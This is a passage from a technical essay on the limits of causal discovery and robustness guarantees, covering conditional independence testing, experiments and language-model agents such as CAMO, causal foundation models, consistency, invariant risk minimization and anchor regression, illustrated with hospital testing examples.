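Step 2 of the PC algorithm runs a long series of conditional independence tests. With ten variables, there are 11,520 possible tests (45 pairs, each with 256 possible sets of other variables to adjust for), though the algorithm usually doesn't have to run them all. A wrong result can delete a real link or keep a false one, and an error in one link can change the inferred direction of others.

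*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that there is no general way to test whether two variables are still dependent after adjusting for a third, if the third is continuous, such as blood pressure. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the true distribution, then it also detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time, no matter how many records it uses. Such a test is no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random in one case out of twenty.

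He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the result with an example in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*. C is a random number, and its thirtieth decimal place is a digit from 0 to 9. A is that digit plus random noise, and B is the same digit plus separate noise. A and B have a correlation of about 0.89, and an analyst who adjusts for C in any ordinary way will still find it. But the digit explains the whole correlation and is part of C, so A and B are independent given C. For every real dependence, there is an independent case with a hidden explanation like this one that the test cannot distinguish from it.

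Despite the theorem, conditional independence can be tested in some cases. If the variable to adjust for, C, has only a few values, such as sick and healthy, the analyst can test for independence within each group. A test is also possible if the analyst knows how one of the two other variables depends on C, for example because the hospital drew lots with known probabilities. Otherwise, the analyst has to assume something about the data, usually that similar values of C have similar effects.

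Shah and Peters propose a test that makes this assumption easier to judge. To test whether orders and disease are independent given blood pressure, an analyst predicts each of them from blood pressure, using any regression method, and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The false-alarm rate is reliable in large samples if the predictions are good enough that the product of their two mean squared errors, measured against the best possible predictions, shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Choosing a suitable regression still takes knowledge of the field, but statisticians have plenty of practice at it.

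This test can miss dependences because it averages over all patients. A positive link at low blood pressure and an equally strong negative one at high blood pressure would cancel out. More flexible tests can also fail. He et al. doubt that hidden digits explain the failures seen in practice. They trace the false alarms of a popular flexible test to ordinary errors in its prediction step. The adjustments that made this test better at finding real dependences also tended to produce more false alarms.

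### Experiments, and simulators where they are cheap

If a hospital drew lots to decide who gets a test, no hidden variable could influence who gets it. Experiments also determine the direction of causal links, as in the example of the drug that blocks MEK. Earlier results reviewed in *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) show that nine experiments, each on a single variable, are enough to recover a graph of ten variables. If each experiment can change many variables at once, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of variables.

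Researchers can't assign ages to patients, and it would be unethical to assign them diseases. Trials of treatments are possible but slow and expensive, and they usually test only one arrow in the graph or measure one total effect. Experiments are much easier on cells. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) analyses a dataset of more than 640,000 human cells in which researchers suppressed 2,024 genes, one at a time.

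*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* also provides new bounds on the share of true arrows whose direction the method fails to recover when experimenters choose their targets at random. In dense graphs, where any two variables have a fixed chance of a direct link, the expected share shrinks as the graph grows, so a graph ten times as large has about a tenth of the error. In sparse graphs, where each variable has only a few links on average, the expected share stays below a constant but doesn't have to shrink. However, the actual share varies less from one graph to another as the graphs grow, so the error becomes more predictable.

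This is progress, because earlier theory mostly dealt with the worst possible graph, and the new bounds allow hidden confounders. But the bounds assume that researchers know the exact distribution of the variables with and without each intervention. Each intervention must also noticeably shift every variable it affects, directly or indirectly, so effects that cancel out would be a problem here too.

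In a simulator, experiments require only computing time. *CAMO* (Yu, Guo et al., 2026) describes a system of five language-model agents that searches for causes in simulated societies, whose inhabitants are also controlled by language models. When the system can't determine the direction of a causal arrow from the simulation's records, it runs the simulation twice with the same random numbers, changing one variable between runs, and compares the outcomes.

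Two of the simulations had no known true graph, so Yu and colleagues judged graphs by whether they pointed to effective interventions:

1. For each outcome, such as political polarisation, they fixed a pool of 12 interventions beforehand. Each changed one setting, and many were deliberately weak or irrelevant.
2. They ran every intervention several times and marked it as effective if the outcome changed significantly.
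3. They ranked the interventions by how closely each learned graph connected their settings to the outcome.

On average, 60% of CAMO's top five interventions were effective for each of the three outcomes. The best of the other methods achieved 40% for coordination between agents, 50% for polarisation and 26% for the spread of inflammatory messages.

Judging a graph by its practical use is attractive because the true graph is unknown in most real applications too, but this version is rather coarse. The coordination simulation had only five adjustable settings for its 12 interventions, so several interventions must have shared a setting and received the same score. Even with a perfect graph, the method could not have distinguished a strong change from a weak one in the same setting. The pool of interventions also had to exist before the comparison, so the method depends on predefined interventions,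 as robustness tests do (premise 1).

A simulator doesn't solve the hospital's problem either, because an experiment in a simulator reveals the simulator's own causal structure. Yu and colleagues say their results may not hold outside the simulator. A tester who trusted a simulated hospital enough to learn a graph from it could also change the testing policy in the simulation and count the model's mistakes, without using a graph.

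### Experts, databases and language models

Experts can supply arrows that are missing from the data, but they may not agree. Suppose two doctors each draw a graph with ten variables and have a 95% chance of making the same choice for each pair of variables. If their disagreements are unrelated, the chance that they agree on all 45 pairs is only about 10%. Some disagreements would not matter to a test of one particular policy. But a doctor may also leave out an arrow because they have no opinion about it, and a reader can't tell this from the graph because a missing arrow can also mean that the doctor believes there is no effect.

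Molecular biologists have built large databases of known causal relationships. Svinin and colleagues recommend starting from them because biomedical samples are often too small to learn a network from data alone. One database, OmniPath, combines more than 100 sources. However, these databases collect interactions observed under many different conditions, and a given tissue may have only some of them. The databases also have large gaps. Phosphorylation is a chemical change that switches many proteins on and off, but Lobentanzer and colleagues report that nobody knows the function of more than 95% of the known phosphorylation events in human cells.

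Language models are a cheap alternative to experts because they have read much of what experts have written. Yu and colleagues compared several ways of using them on a simulated food-delivery platform with a known graph. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of true arrows that the method found and the share of its arrows that were true. All the methods in this table except PC used DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model from 2025:

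| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| PC algorithm, using only records | 0.26 |
| Language model judges each pair separately | 0.44 |
| Language model revises the PC graph | 0.54 |
| Several language-model agents debate the graph | 0.71 |
| Language model builds the graph step by step | 0.74 |
| Language model explains, then decides on, each link in a statistical graph | 0.85 |
| CAMO | 0.96 |

CAMO found every true arrow in the causal graph and added one false one. Its score ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 when it used four other language models. The quality of the graph also depended heavily on how the same language model was asked, so a tester who simply asks a chatbot which variables cause which may get a poor graph.

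The records were less useful here than the language models' background knowledge. Using a different language model, Yu and colleagues also tested CAMO with some of its parts removed. The full version made 5 errors in the graph, compared with 10 without experiments and 23 without the initial hypotheses it extracts from texts.

This is impressive, but food delivery is a favourable case. Most people know roughly how late orders, busy restaurants and riders affect each other, and many texts describe this. The people who built the simulator also had to decide what causes what, so a language model trained on common descriptions of delivery platforms may partly be predicting their choices. But there may be no text describing the habits of doctors at one hospital. Language models have improved since these tests, but a better model would still lack that local information.

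### When nobody has named the variables

The causal graph can also be unavailable because nobody has defined its variables. A chest X-ray, for example, consists of pixels, and an arrow from one pixel to another would be meaningless. The causes are things like tumour size or scanner settings, which the image file doesn't list. Causal representation learning aims to recover such hidden variables, and the arrows between them, from the raw measurements.

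It can't do this from ordinary images alone without further assumptions. Suppose two hidden variables determine an image, tumour size S and tissue density D, and they are independent, standardised and normally distributed. Now define two other variables:

U = (S + D)/√2 and V = (S − D)/√2

U and V are also independent, standardised and normally distributed, and anyone who knows them can calculate S and D. U and V describe any collection of images exactly as well as S and D do. A learning algorithm could therefore learn U and V, which mix the tumour with the healthy tissue.

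An intervention can distinguish between the two descriptions. Suppose it raises tissue density by 1 without changing the tumour. In the first description only D changes, while in the second U rises by 0.71 and V falls by 0.71. If we know that the intervention affected only one hidden variable, the second description must be wrong.

This argument extends to more variables, including cases where some of them cause others. If the measurements are linear mixtures of the hidden variables, one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover them all, apart from their names and scales. Interventions that override a variable's causes also reveal the causal graph's arrows, but those that change how the variable responds to its causes may reveal only which variables are upstream of which. More complicated mixtures, such as real photographs, need more interventions or stronger assumptions.

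Hospitals rarely change one hidden variable at a time. A new scanner may alter brightness, sharpness and noise together, and the patients may change in the same month. According to Svinin and colleagues, causal representation learning for large-scale molecular data is still in development, and researchers are working out what it can identify and under which assumptions.

The right variables may be finer than the measurements even in molecular data, where genes already have names. Svinin and colleagues note that one gene can produce several versions of a protein with different functions, so measuring its total activity may miss a switch between them. Analysing a whole tissue sample at once can also merge mutations from different cells into a combination that no cell has.

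Some researchers infer gene networks from large neural networks trained on the gene activity of millions of cells. They use the attention weights, the numbers that control how strongly one gene's data influence the processing of another's. Kendiukhov tested whether these weights help to predict which genes change their activity after an experimenter suppresses another gene. The weights ranked a gene that changed above one that didn't with a probability of 0.70, no better than simple correlations. A score based only on how much each gene's activity normally varies, regardless of which gene was suppressed, reached 0.88. Across 559,720 pairs of genes, adding attention weights to a prediction from such simple statistics did not improve it.

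The attention weights partly matched known regulatory links in reference databases. Kendiukhov explains that changes are easier to detect in highly variable genes, so knowing which genes vary helps more on this task than knowing what regulates them. A real link may also have little visible effect because the cell compensates. A graph can therefore look right to a biologist and still be of little help to a tester in predicting the effect of an intervention.

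### New discovery models, and why simulated success may not transfer

Causal discovery has improved quickly in 2026. Some causal foundation models now predict the graph itself, either alongside the effects of interventions or instead of them. Given a new table of data, they estimate the probability of every possible arrow in one step, without running thousands of independence tests.

*A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues, 2026) presents one of these models, TabPFN-CFM. On synthetic data with types of mechanisms absent from its training data, it had a 0.89 probability of scoring a true arrow above an absent one, compared with 0.69 for the PC algorithm. It also estimates which pairs of variables have a hidden common cause. It scored 0.83 on this task, while FCI scored 0.56, little better than chance.

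Such a model can't tell from the data which graph in an equivalence class is correct. The graphs in a class fit the data equally well, so the model's answer depends on which of them was more common in its training data. In one small example, Zhu and colleagues gave TabPFN-CFM data from a graph with four arrows. The model assigned each true arrow a probability of at least 78%, but also assigned 46% to an arrow that didn't exist.

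When Zhu and colleagues gave the model the true causal graph, its error in predicting the effects of interventions on the synthetic data fell only from 0.765 to 0.739. On one of two datasets based on real applications, the error was slightly higher with the graph than without it. So a model that averages over plausible graphs may sometimes predict a treatment's effect nearly as well as one that knows the right graph. These experiments don't show whether this holds for the worst case over many interventions.

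Li and colleagues compared another model of this type, TabCausal, with older methods on simulated and real data. GIES and DAGMA search for the graph with the best statistical score, and AVICI is an earlier neural network for causal discovery. The table shows average F1 scores:

| Data | TabCausal | Best other method | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, observational | 0.81 | 0.72 (DAGMA) | 0.50 |
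| Simulated, with some interventions | 0.95 | 0.84 (AVICI) | – |
| Simulated scenarios with named variables, observational | 0.68 | 0.70 (GIES) | 0.65 |
| The same scenarios, with some interventions | 0.97 | 0.94 (AVICI) | – |
| Real, observational | 0.32 | 0.29 (GIES) | 0.18 |
| Real, with some interventions | 0.42 | 0.29 (GIES) | – |

TabCausal is a step forward, especially when the data include interventions, but it scores less than half as high on real data as on the main simulated benchmark. The 13 real datasets include measurements of proteins, an online shop's software and physical test devices, and the results with interventions come from only seven of them. Li and colleagues say TabCausal doesn't handle hidden confounders or feedback between variables, both of which are common in hospitals.

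*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) had already shown one reason why simulations can be too easy for algorithms that infer causal graphs. In a typical simulation, each variable is the sum of its causes' effects and new noise. In a chain where every arrow has strength 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the first variable has variance 1, the second 2 and the third 3. An algorithm can therefore find the causal order by sorting the variables by variance, without learning anything about causation.

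In real data, a variable's variance depends on its units. If a hospital records age in months instead of years, the variance of age becomes 144 times as large, but age keeps its place in the causal order. Reisach and colleagues showed that simply sorting variables by variance could match some well-known algorithms on common benchmarks. When they rescaled all variables to the same variance, those algorithms no longer found the true graph or even its equivalence class. Rescaling doesn't make simulations fully realistic, because it leaves a pattern in the covariances that an algorithm could still exploit.

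Li and colleagues' results show that a method's accuracy can depend heavily on the simulator. DAGMA was the best of the older methods on their main observational benchmark, with an F1 score of 0.72, but it scored only 0.28 on the scenarios with named variables. The PC algorithm's score rose from 0.50 to 0.65. Differences in variance may explain part of these changes, but the two benchmarks also differ in their mechanisms and noise.

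On the real observational data, eight of the other 11 methods had a lower F1 score than RandomRegress, a control method that puts the variables in a random order and fits regressions. This comparison makes RandomRegress look better than it was, because it drew many false arrows and did badly on the total number of errors. Still, a user who chose one of the established methods because it did well in simulations could easily have ended up with a graph of very little value.

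Li and colleagues also report a score that is more relevant to robustness tests than F1. It counts the pairs of variables for which the graph would lead to a wrong calculation of how intervening on one affects the other. On the real data with interventions, TabCausal averaged 147 such errors and AVICI 88, although TabCausal found the arrows more accurately. The method with the lowest average, 85, had an F1 score of 0.02, so a low count doesn't prove that a graph is useful either. A hospital that wants to test one change in its ordering policy would probably learn more by asking its doctors what makes them order the test.

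## What guarantees in the limit of unlimited data promise

Suppose the doctors' answers give the hospital a correct graph. According to premise 4, the theoretical guarantees would still generally be asymptotic, requiring unlimited data or unlimited environments. An environment is a setting that supplies its own data, such as one hospital or one year. "Asymptotic" can refer to three different kinds of result here:

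- Anyone who knew the exact probabilities of all the recorded variables could calculate the quantity in question. Statisticians call this identification.
- An estimate comes ever closer to the true value as the number of records grows. This is consistency.
- A method finds a rule that works in new environments once it has learned from enough different ones.

One kind of result can hold without the others. Ten million records from one hospital still come from a single environment. A quantity that the exact probabilities determine may be practically impossible to estimate from a few thousand patients.

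### Pointwise and uniform consistency

Consistency itself comes in a weak and a strong form. Let P be one of the probability distributions that a method's assumptions allow, and n the number of records:

- Pointwise consistency: for every P, the chance of a wrong answer approaches 0 as n grows.
- Uniform consistency: the highest chance of a wrong answer over all P approaches 0 as n grows.

When a method tests whether an effect exists, the strong form of the guarantee allows it to miss effects below a chosen size, because no method can detect arbitrarily small ones.

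A researcher using a uniformly consistent method can work out in advance how many records will keep the chance of error below 5%, whatever the truth is. If the method is only pointwise consistent, the number needed depends on the truth, which the researcher does not yet know.

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, proved that causal searches like the PC algorithm have only the weak form if there may be hidden common causes. In their example, X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z stands for all the unrecorded common causes. The variables are standardised and the effects are linear, so the correlation between smoking and disease is

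corr(X, Y) = b + a × c

where b is the effect of smoking on disease, and a and c are the effects of Z on smoking and on disease. If the data show no correlation, the search concludes that smoking doesn't cause the disease. If they show one, the search returns "no conclusion", because Z could explain it.

With a = 0.9, c = −0.8 and b = 0.72, the correlation is exactly zero although smoking has a large effect. The faithfulness assumption rules out this case but allows b = 0.73, which gives a correlation of 0.01. A search with 10,000 records would usually miss that correlation and wrongly conclude that smoking has no effect. With far more records it would detect the correlation, but it could still make the same error at b = 0.721, where the correlation is 0.001. For each value of b that faithfulness allows, the search eventually gets the right answer as records are added, but no fixed number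 of records is enough for every value.

Robins and colleagues prove that no test avoids this problem, and that no valid confidence interval reliably shrinks to the true effect. The same problem arises when the time order is unknown, even without hidden variables. Uniformly consistent tests do exist for randomised experiments, and for cases where the researcher records the common causes and these take only a few values.

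The theorem describes a worst case, and the troublesome values of b become rarer as the sample grows. Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with fixed prior beliefs could reasonably expect to reach the truth, but only if those beliefs give the absence of confounding a probability that is not tiny relative to the sample size. Many epidemiologists would probably not give it such a probability in an observational study of smoking.

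Another response is to assume that near-cancellations don't occur. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* shows that the usual algorithms become uniformly consistent if there are no hidden common causes and every correlation the graph implies exceeds some fixed size. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) reaches a similar result from another strengthened assumption. But such assumptions may often be false, since near-cancellations were common in the random graphs Uhler and colleagues generated.

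This problem mostly affects people who want to learn the graph from data. A hospital can avoid it if its doctors have supplied the relevant arrows and its records include the few things that influence test orders. That hospital's difficulty is more likely to be having too few suitable patients.

### How slowly an estimate can converge

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records and wants to know how its model would perform on sicker patients. A severity score in the old data follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the new population the mean is d and the spread is the same. If the link between score and disease stays as it was, reweighting gives a consistent estimate. Each old patient with score x receives the weight

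w(x) = exp(d × x − d²/2)

which is how much more common that score is in the new population. At d = 2, a patient with a score of 2 counts 7.4 times and a patient with a score of 0 counts 0.14 times, so a few patients dominate the estimate. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give roughly the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) ≈ 10,000 × exp(−d²)

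The second step works because the weights average 1 and their squares average exp(d²).

| Shift d | Effective sample size | Old patients who score above the new mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 3,679 | 1,587 |
| 2 | 183 | 228 |
| 3 | about 1 | about 13 |

For a model with an error rate of 11%, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points with no shift, 1 point at d = 1 and 4.5 points at d = 2. At d = 3 the estimate is useless, because half of the new patients score above 3 but only about 13 of the old ones did. The hospital would need about eight million records to bring the effective sample size up to 1,000. The estimate is consistent for every d, so the hospital can't learn any of this from a proof of consistency.

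Small shifts in several variables add up. If four independent variables each shift by one standard deviation, the effective sample size is again 183, and with ten such variables it is below one. A hospital that records hundreds of variables could easily have an effective sample size this small, even if no single variable has shifted dramatically.

A causal graph helps a lot here, because the weights need to cover only the mechanism that changes. Under the guideline, for example, doctors test 90% of sick patients instead of 80%, and 50% of healthy patients instead of 10%. Healthy patients who were tested then get a weight of 5, and the other weights are close to 1 or below it. The effective sample size is about 3,800 out of 10,000, however many other variables the hospital records. Wider shifts still require much more data, as they do for the worst-subpopulation method.

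### Invariant risk minimization and the number of environments

Some methods try to do without a causal graph by comparing environments. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a classifier trained on photographs of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly in deserts. It learns to recognise the landscape and fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. A method given each picture's country could learn to ignore the grass, because the link between cows and grass varies between the countries while the link between cows and their shape presumably doesn't.

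Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns this into an optimisation problem. It looks for features Φ and a classifier w that uses them:

minimise the sum of R_e(w, Φ) over all training environments e, where w must be the best possible classifier on Φ in every e

R_e is the expected loss in environment e. The exact problem is hard to solve, so the practical version adds a penalty that grows when w could be improved in some environment.

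Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The noise in X₁ and Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both, so IRM would keep X₁ and drop X₂.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that for linear models, features that are invariant across the training environments are invariant in every environment if there are more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments. The number of inputs is d, and r is the number of independent features the method keeps. With 100 inputs and 10 features, this means more than 100 environments. The paper calls this condition pessimistic and reports that two environments were often enough in practice. It gives no comparable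 proof for nonlinear models, which include all the image classifiers that motivated the method.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes invariant risk minimization (IRM) under the favorable assumption of unlimited data from every environment. In its model, some features have the same relationship with the label in every environment, while the relationship between "environmental features" and the label varies. If everything is linear, the best IRM solution ignores the environmental features if and only if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, the best solution relies on them and performs better in training than the predictor IRM is meant to find.

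For example, suppose two hospitals record how many tests and prescriptions each patient gets. At the first, sick patients average 3 more tests and 1 more prescription than healthy ones. At the second, they average 1 more test and 3 more prescriptions. Neither count has a stable link with disease, so IRM should drop both. But their sum averages 4 higher for sick patients at both hospitals. If the hospitals are otherwise alike, the best rule based on the sum is the same at both, so IRM will keep it.

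A third hospital might give everyone the same tests but give sick patients only 1 more prescription than healthy ones. The difference in the sum would be 1 there, so IRM would have to drop the sum. No other weighted combination of the two counts gives the same difference at all three hospitals. Two environmental features therefore require three hospitals. The 24 hospitals in the sepsis alert study would be enough for at most 23 such features, but a classifier for medical images could easily have thousands.

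For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that almost satisfies the IRM penalty and matches the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data. With 100 environmental features, the two predictors can differ on as few as four cases in a million. Yet in an environment far enough from the training ones, this predictor behaves like an ordinary model trained without any invariance requirement. If the environmental features' link with the label is strongly reversed there, it can misclassify more than 97% of cases.

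The proof shows that such a predictor exists and would be very hard to detect, not that training would produce it. But it does mean that unlimited records can't be relied on to make up for missing environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also point out that if the training environments covered nearly every possibility, ordinary training would probably do just as well.

### Guarantees for a finite sample

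Premise 4 has clear counterexamples. The circuit bounds on interventional robustness involve no sample at all and hold exactly for the network that the tester supplies. A more surprising one is invariant causal prediction, the method from which IRM took its main idea. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, designed it to find direct causes of a target variable from data collected in several environments:

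1. Take every possible set of the other variables, including the empty set.
2. Test whether the target's relationship with that set is the same in all environments.
3. Return only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

Suppose the target is disease, the other variables are age and whether a test was ordered, and the data come from two hospitals with different testing policies and older patients at the second. The empty set fails because disease is more common at the second hospital. The set containing only age passes because patients of the same age have the same risk at both hospitals. Any set that includes the test order fails because an order is stronger evidence of disease at one hospital than at the other, even among patients of the same age. The method therefore correctly returns age.

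The guarantee is

P(every returned variable is a direct cause) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the false-alarm rate of the test, for example 5%. The proof is short. If the true set of causes passes, the method can return only variables from that set. So it can go wrong only if the test rejects the true set, and a valid test does this at most 5% of the time. For linear models with normally distributed errors, Peters and colleagues supply a test that is valid at any sample size. The user doesn't need a graph, or even to know which variables the environments changed.

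This guarantee holds for finite samples, but a method that always returned no causes would also satisfy it. If the patients at the two hospitals were equally old, disease would be equally common at both, so the empty set would pass and the method would return no causes. With data from only one hospital, it would almost always return none, however many records it had.

The guarantee also requires that no environment changes how the target responds to its causes. If the second hospital vaccinated its patients, age would fail the test as well. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) notes that hidden variables can also break the invariance. In a hospital, unrecorded frailty could easily do this.

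Outside the linear case, a valid test is hard to find. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) simulated five environments with ten variables and measured how often different tests rejected the true causes, which should have been 5% of the time. For linear mechanisms, one natural design rejected them 49% of the time, and the test that Shah and Peters proposed rejected them every time. Patel's preferred design rejected them 6% to 9% of the time across three kinds of mechanism.

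The failures occur because environments have to differ a lot to be informative, but then the variables almost determine which environment a record comes from, and Shah and Peters's test becomes unreliable. In a harder simulation with 1,000 variables and four true causes, Patel's version of the method returned no false causes at a sample size of 2,000, but it found only 41% of the true ones. At a sample size of 1,000, it returned an average of 0.38 false causes. These averages are rough because they come from only eight simulations.

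*PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2022) gives finite bounds on the data needed for the approach behind IRM. The bounds assume linear models and training and future environments drawn at random from the same collection. If a set of features is approximately invariant in enough training environments, then with high probability it stays approximately invariant in all but a small share δ′ of future ones. The bound on the number of training environments grows in proportion to n⁴/δ′, where n is the number of variables, and the bound on records per environment grows slightly faster than n³.

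With ten variables and δ′ = 5%, n⁴/δ′ is 200,000 environments, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. If the interventions only set the values of the same three variables, the figure falls to 1,620. No hospital network could supply that many environments in either case. But in the paper's simulation with seven variables, between 3 and 20 training environments were enough for most of the approximately invariant sets to carry over to a large percentage of 100 new environments. The bound is therefore probably very pessimistic for typical cases.

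The guarantee's other limitation is that it allows failures in rare environments. Parulekar and colleagues describe a chain of variables in which the first is always 1. Each later variable either copies the one before it or is set to 0, with equal probability, and the last one determines the target. If any link is cut, the last variable is 0, so the first variable seems to have a constant relationship with the target. That relationship changes only when every link is intact, which happens in about one in a million environments for a chain of 21 variables. A training set would almost certainly not include such an environment, and a predictor could fail there without violating the guarantee. Interventional robustness depends on the worst case in the set, so this guarantee doesn't establish it.

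A finite-sample guarantee can also apply to a quantity other than the one of interest. *CausalGuard* (2026) produces ranges for a treatment's effect on an individual. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so the method calculates a stand-in for the effect, and its finite-sample guarantee covers only the stand-in. The guarantee also assumes that the old and new patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption would generally fail if the testing policy changed between the old and new patients.

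Premise 4 is therefore true of many results but not of the whole field. A hospital that dismissed every guarantee as asymptotic would overlook some useful ones. It would do better to check which assumptions each guarantee depends on and whether the guarantee is strong enough to matter.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

More records of the same kind reduce random error, and they help with patients who are rare in the data. In the severity example at d = 3, a million records would raise the effective sample size from about 1 to 123. But if doctors at a hospital never test anyone under 30, neither more records nor reweighting can provide evidence about tested patients in their twenties. An analyst could extrapolate from older patients, but the estimate would then depend on an assumption about how age matters that more records of older patients couldn't confirm.

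A wrong graph is worse, because more data makes the wrong answer look more trustworthy. In the three-graph example, an analyst who wrongly believed that the test causes the disease would expect the rule's accuracy to stay at 73% when the hospital tests everyone, but it would fall to 50%. The analyst's 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 76% with 1,000 records, and from 72.9% to 73.1% with a million.

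More records also cannot add an intervention that the tester left out of the set. A different kind of data can help. For example, a short trial that tested everyone would show that the graph is wrong, which a million of the old records could not do.

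## Do causal predictors hold up when the setting changes?

A hospital can't run a trial before every change, so it might prefer a model that stays accurate whatever changes. The standard proposal is a causal predictor, which uses only the causal parents of the quantity it predicts. In the laboratory example, it would use only age, so changes in testing policy wouldn't make it less accurate, just as with the age rule. But it would also ignore the test result, because the result is an effect of the disease, and few doctors would want a diagnostic tool that ignores test results.

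### The guarantee and its price

The best-known argument for causal predictors is a worst-case guarantee. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, state it for linear models, which multiply each feature by a coefficient and add up the results:

causal coefficients = the b that minimises the maximum of E[(Y − Xb)²] over all interventions on the features X

The causal predictor has the smallest worst-case squared error of any linear predictor if interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large. This requires that the features include all causal parents of the target Y, and that the mechanism of Y stays the same in the new setting. The causal predictor's error is then the noise in Y, which no intervention on the features can change. Any other linear predictor gives some feature the wrong coefficient, so its error grows without limit as interventions on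 that feature get larger.

A small example shows how large the intervention has to be. Let X₁ be a risk factor, Y the severity of a disease, and X₂ a blood marker that rises with severity:

- X₁ is standard normal
- Y = X₁ + noise
- X₂ = Y + noise

Both noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The causal predictor estimates Y as X₁, with a squared error of 1. An ordinary regression on both features estimates Y as (X₁ + X₂)/2, with a squared error of 0.5. If the hospital buys a machine that reads the marker too high by d, the ordinary prediction rises by d/2 and its squared error becomes 0.5 + d²/4. The causal predictor then has the smaller error only if d exceeds √2, or about 1.41. That is about 0.8 of the marker's standard deviation, which would be a very large error for laboratory equipment.

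The type of change matters as well as its size. If the machine breaks and reports the same value k for everyone, the marker no longer carries information about the disease. The ordinary regression then has an error of 1.25 + k²/4, which is higher than the causal predictor's error even if k is zero, the marker's old average.

The causal predictor can do worse than ordinary regression when the mechanism of Y changes. Suppose a new strain makes everyone's disease more severe by an amount c. The strain doesn't affect the risk factor, so the causal predictor's error rises to 1 + c². The marker rises with the disease, which limits the ordinary regression's error to 0.5 + c²/4. The causal predictor is therefore worse for every value of c. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which a hidden common cause of the feature and the target shifts, and the causal coefficient has a larger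 error than ordinary regression at every size of shift.

### Protecting against shifts of limited size

If nobody expects the new machine to be wrong by more than 2, neither predictor is the best choice. A predictor that gives X₁ a weight of 5/6 and X₂ a weight of 1/6 has a smaller worst-case error than both:

| Error in the marker (d) | X₁ only | Ordinary regression | Weights 5/6 and 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
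| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4.50 | 1.17 |

Anchor regression finds such compromises from data. The anchor is a recorded variable that helps to explain why the data differ and that none of the other variables affect, such as which hospital a record comes from. With hospitals as the anchor, the method chooses the coefficients that minimise this sum over all training hospitals e:

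(sum of squared errors in e) + (γ − 1) × n_e × (average error in e)²

Here n_e is the number of records from hospital e. With γ = 1 the penalty disappears, leaving ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises a predictor more heavily for predictions that are systematically too high at one hospital and too low at another.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, minimising this sum also minimises the worst-case prediction error over a set of shifts. These shifts lie in the same directions as the differences between the training hospitals, and their maximum size grows with √γ. Suppose half of the training records come from a hospital whose machine reads the marker 1 too high, and half from one whose machine reads it 1 too low. Setting γ = 4 then protects against machine errors of up to 2 and gives exactly the weights 5/6 and 1/6. As γ grows without limit, the weight on the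 marker approaches zero and the predictor approaches the causal one.

The compromise can also help when there is a hidden common cause. In an example with one feature, the true causal coefficient is 1, but ordinary regression estimates it as 1.66 because a hidden variable raises both the feature and the target. When the feature shifts by 1.8, the squared error is 5.0 with the causal coefficient, 4.7 with the ordinary regression coefficient, and 4.3 with anchor regression at γ = 5, which gives a coefficient of about 1.29. The causal coefficient has a lower error than anchor regression only for shifts larger than about 3.5.

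Anchor regression needs no causal graph, but it protects only against shifts in directions that appear in the training data. If both hospitals in the example had used accurate machines, the method would offer no protection against a faulty one. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) describes a linear example with two environments in which anchor regression never reaches the causal coefficients, however large γ becomes. Choosing γ also requires judging how much larger future shifts will be than past ones.

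### Sixteen prediction tasks

The linear example can't show whether real changes are large enough, or of the right kind, for causal predictors to do better. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 tasks with real data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task, they trained models on data from some settings and measured their accuracy in another.

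They sorted the features by consulting published research and, for the intensive-care tasks, a doctor:

- Causal: the feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature.
- Arguably causal: all the causal features, plus those that affect the target but might also be affected by it, and those that plausibly affect it.
- Anti-causal: the target almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.

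For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure was anti-causal. Some features, such as the year of a survey, fitted none of these groups.

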